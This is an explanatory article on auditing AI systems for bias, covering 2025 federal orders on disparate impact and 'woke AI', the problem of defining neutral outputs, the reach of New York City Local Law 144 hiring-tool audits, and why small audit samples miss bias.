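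The federal government has moved away from the idea behind the impact ratio. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. Supporters of the order argue that such rules push employers to balance their numbers by race and sex instead of hiring on merit. Defenders of the rules reply that intent is hard to prove and that many harmful practices are unintentional. For example, the developer of the hospital risk score never set out to disadvantage Black patients.

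### Whose standard of neutrality?

A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort answers, and criticized a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist, arguing that the Constitution bars politicians from using their power to change what chatbots say.

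The order identifies a real type of error, because a picture of a historical pope as a woman is inaccurate. But many requests have no single accurate answer. An image generator asked for pictures of CEOs could show 11% women to match the search results that Kay and colleagues studied, 27% to match the employment figures they used, or 50% to avoid suggesting that the job belongs to men. Someone who cares most about accuracy could call 50% biased, while someone who wants to avoid repeating past exclusion could object to 27%. An audit can precisely measure the share of women in the pictures, but it can't determine which share is neutral.

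Paired tests of political bias have a similar problem. An auditor can ask a chatbot to assess the same kind of claim from two parties and compare the answers, but if one claim is true and the other false, a truthful chatbot should treat them differently. The order's two requirements can therefore conflict unless the auditor chooses claims with equally good evidence, and the parties may dispute the auditor's judgement of that evidence.

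### Do audits reach users?

Local Law 144 is partly meant to help job seekers choose where to apply. The students who searched for audits as if they were job seekers found them hard to locate and use. Employers post them in different places on their websites, and the city keeps no central list. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so readers couldn't see what had changed.

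Applicants who find an audit can decide not to apply, but they may not be able to get a human assessment instead, because the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Applicants also don't know whether a human would be fairer, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for their recruiters.

There is little direct evidence on whether reading an audit changes people's trust. Reassuring facts about training data have raised trust in experiments even when they didn't guarantee fairness, and a statement that a tool has "passed" could easily do the same. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools had passed, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor said a tool had failed. A vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening wasn't influenced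 by "any biases", although the law requires tests for only a few.

Even an honest auditor can give false assurance if the sample is too small. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool on 50 pairs of equally qualified applicants, each a man and a woman, and reports "no significant bias". If the tool chooses the man 60% of the time, an audit this small will miss the bias about three times in four. Readers could judge the result better if the auditor also published the smallest bias the test was likely to detect. With 50 pairs, the tool would have to choose the man about 70% of the time.
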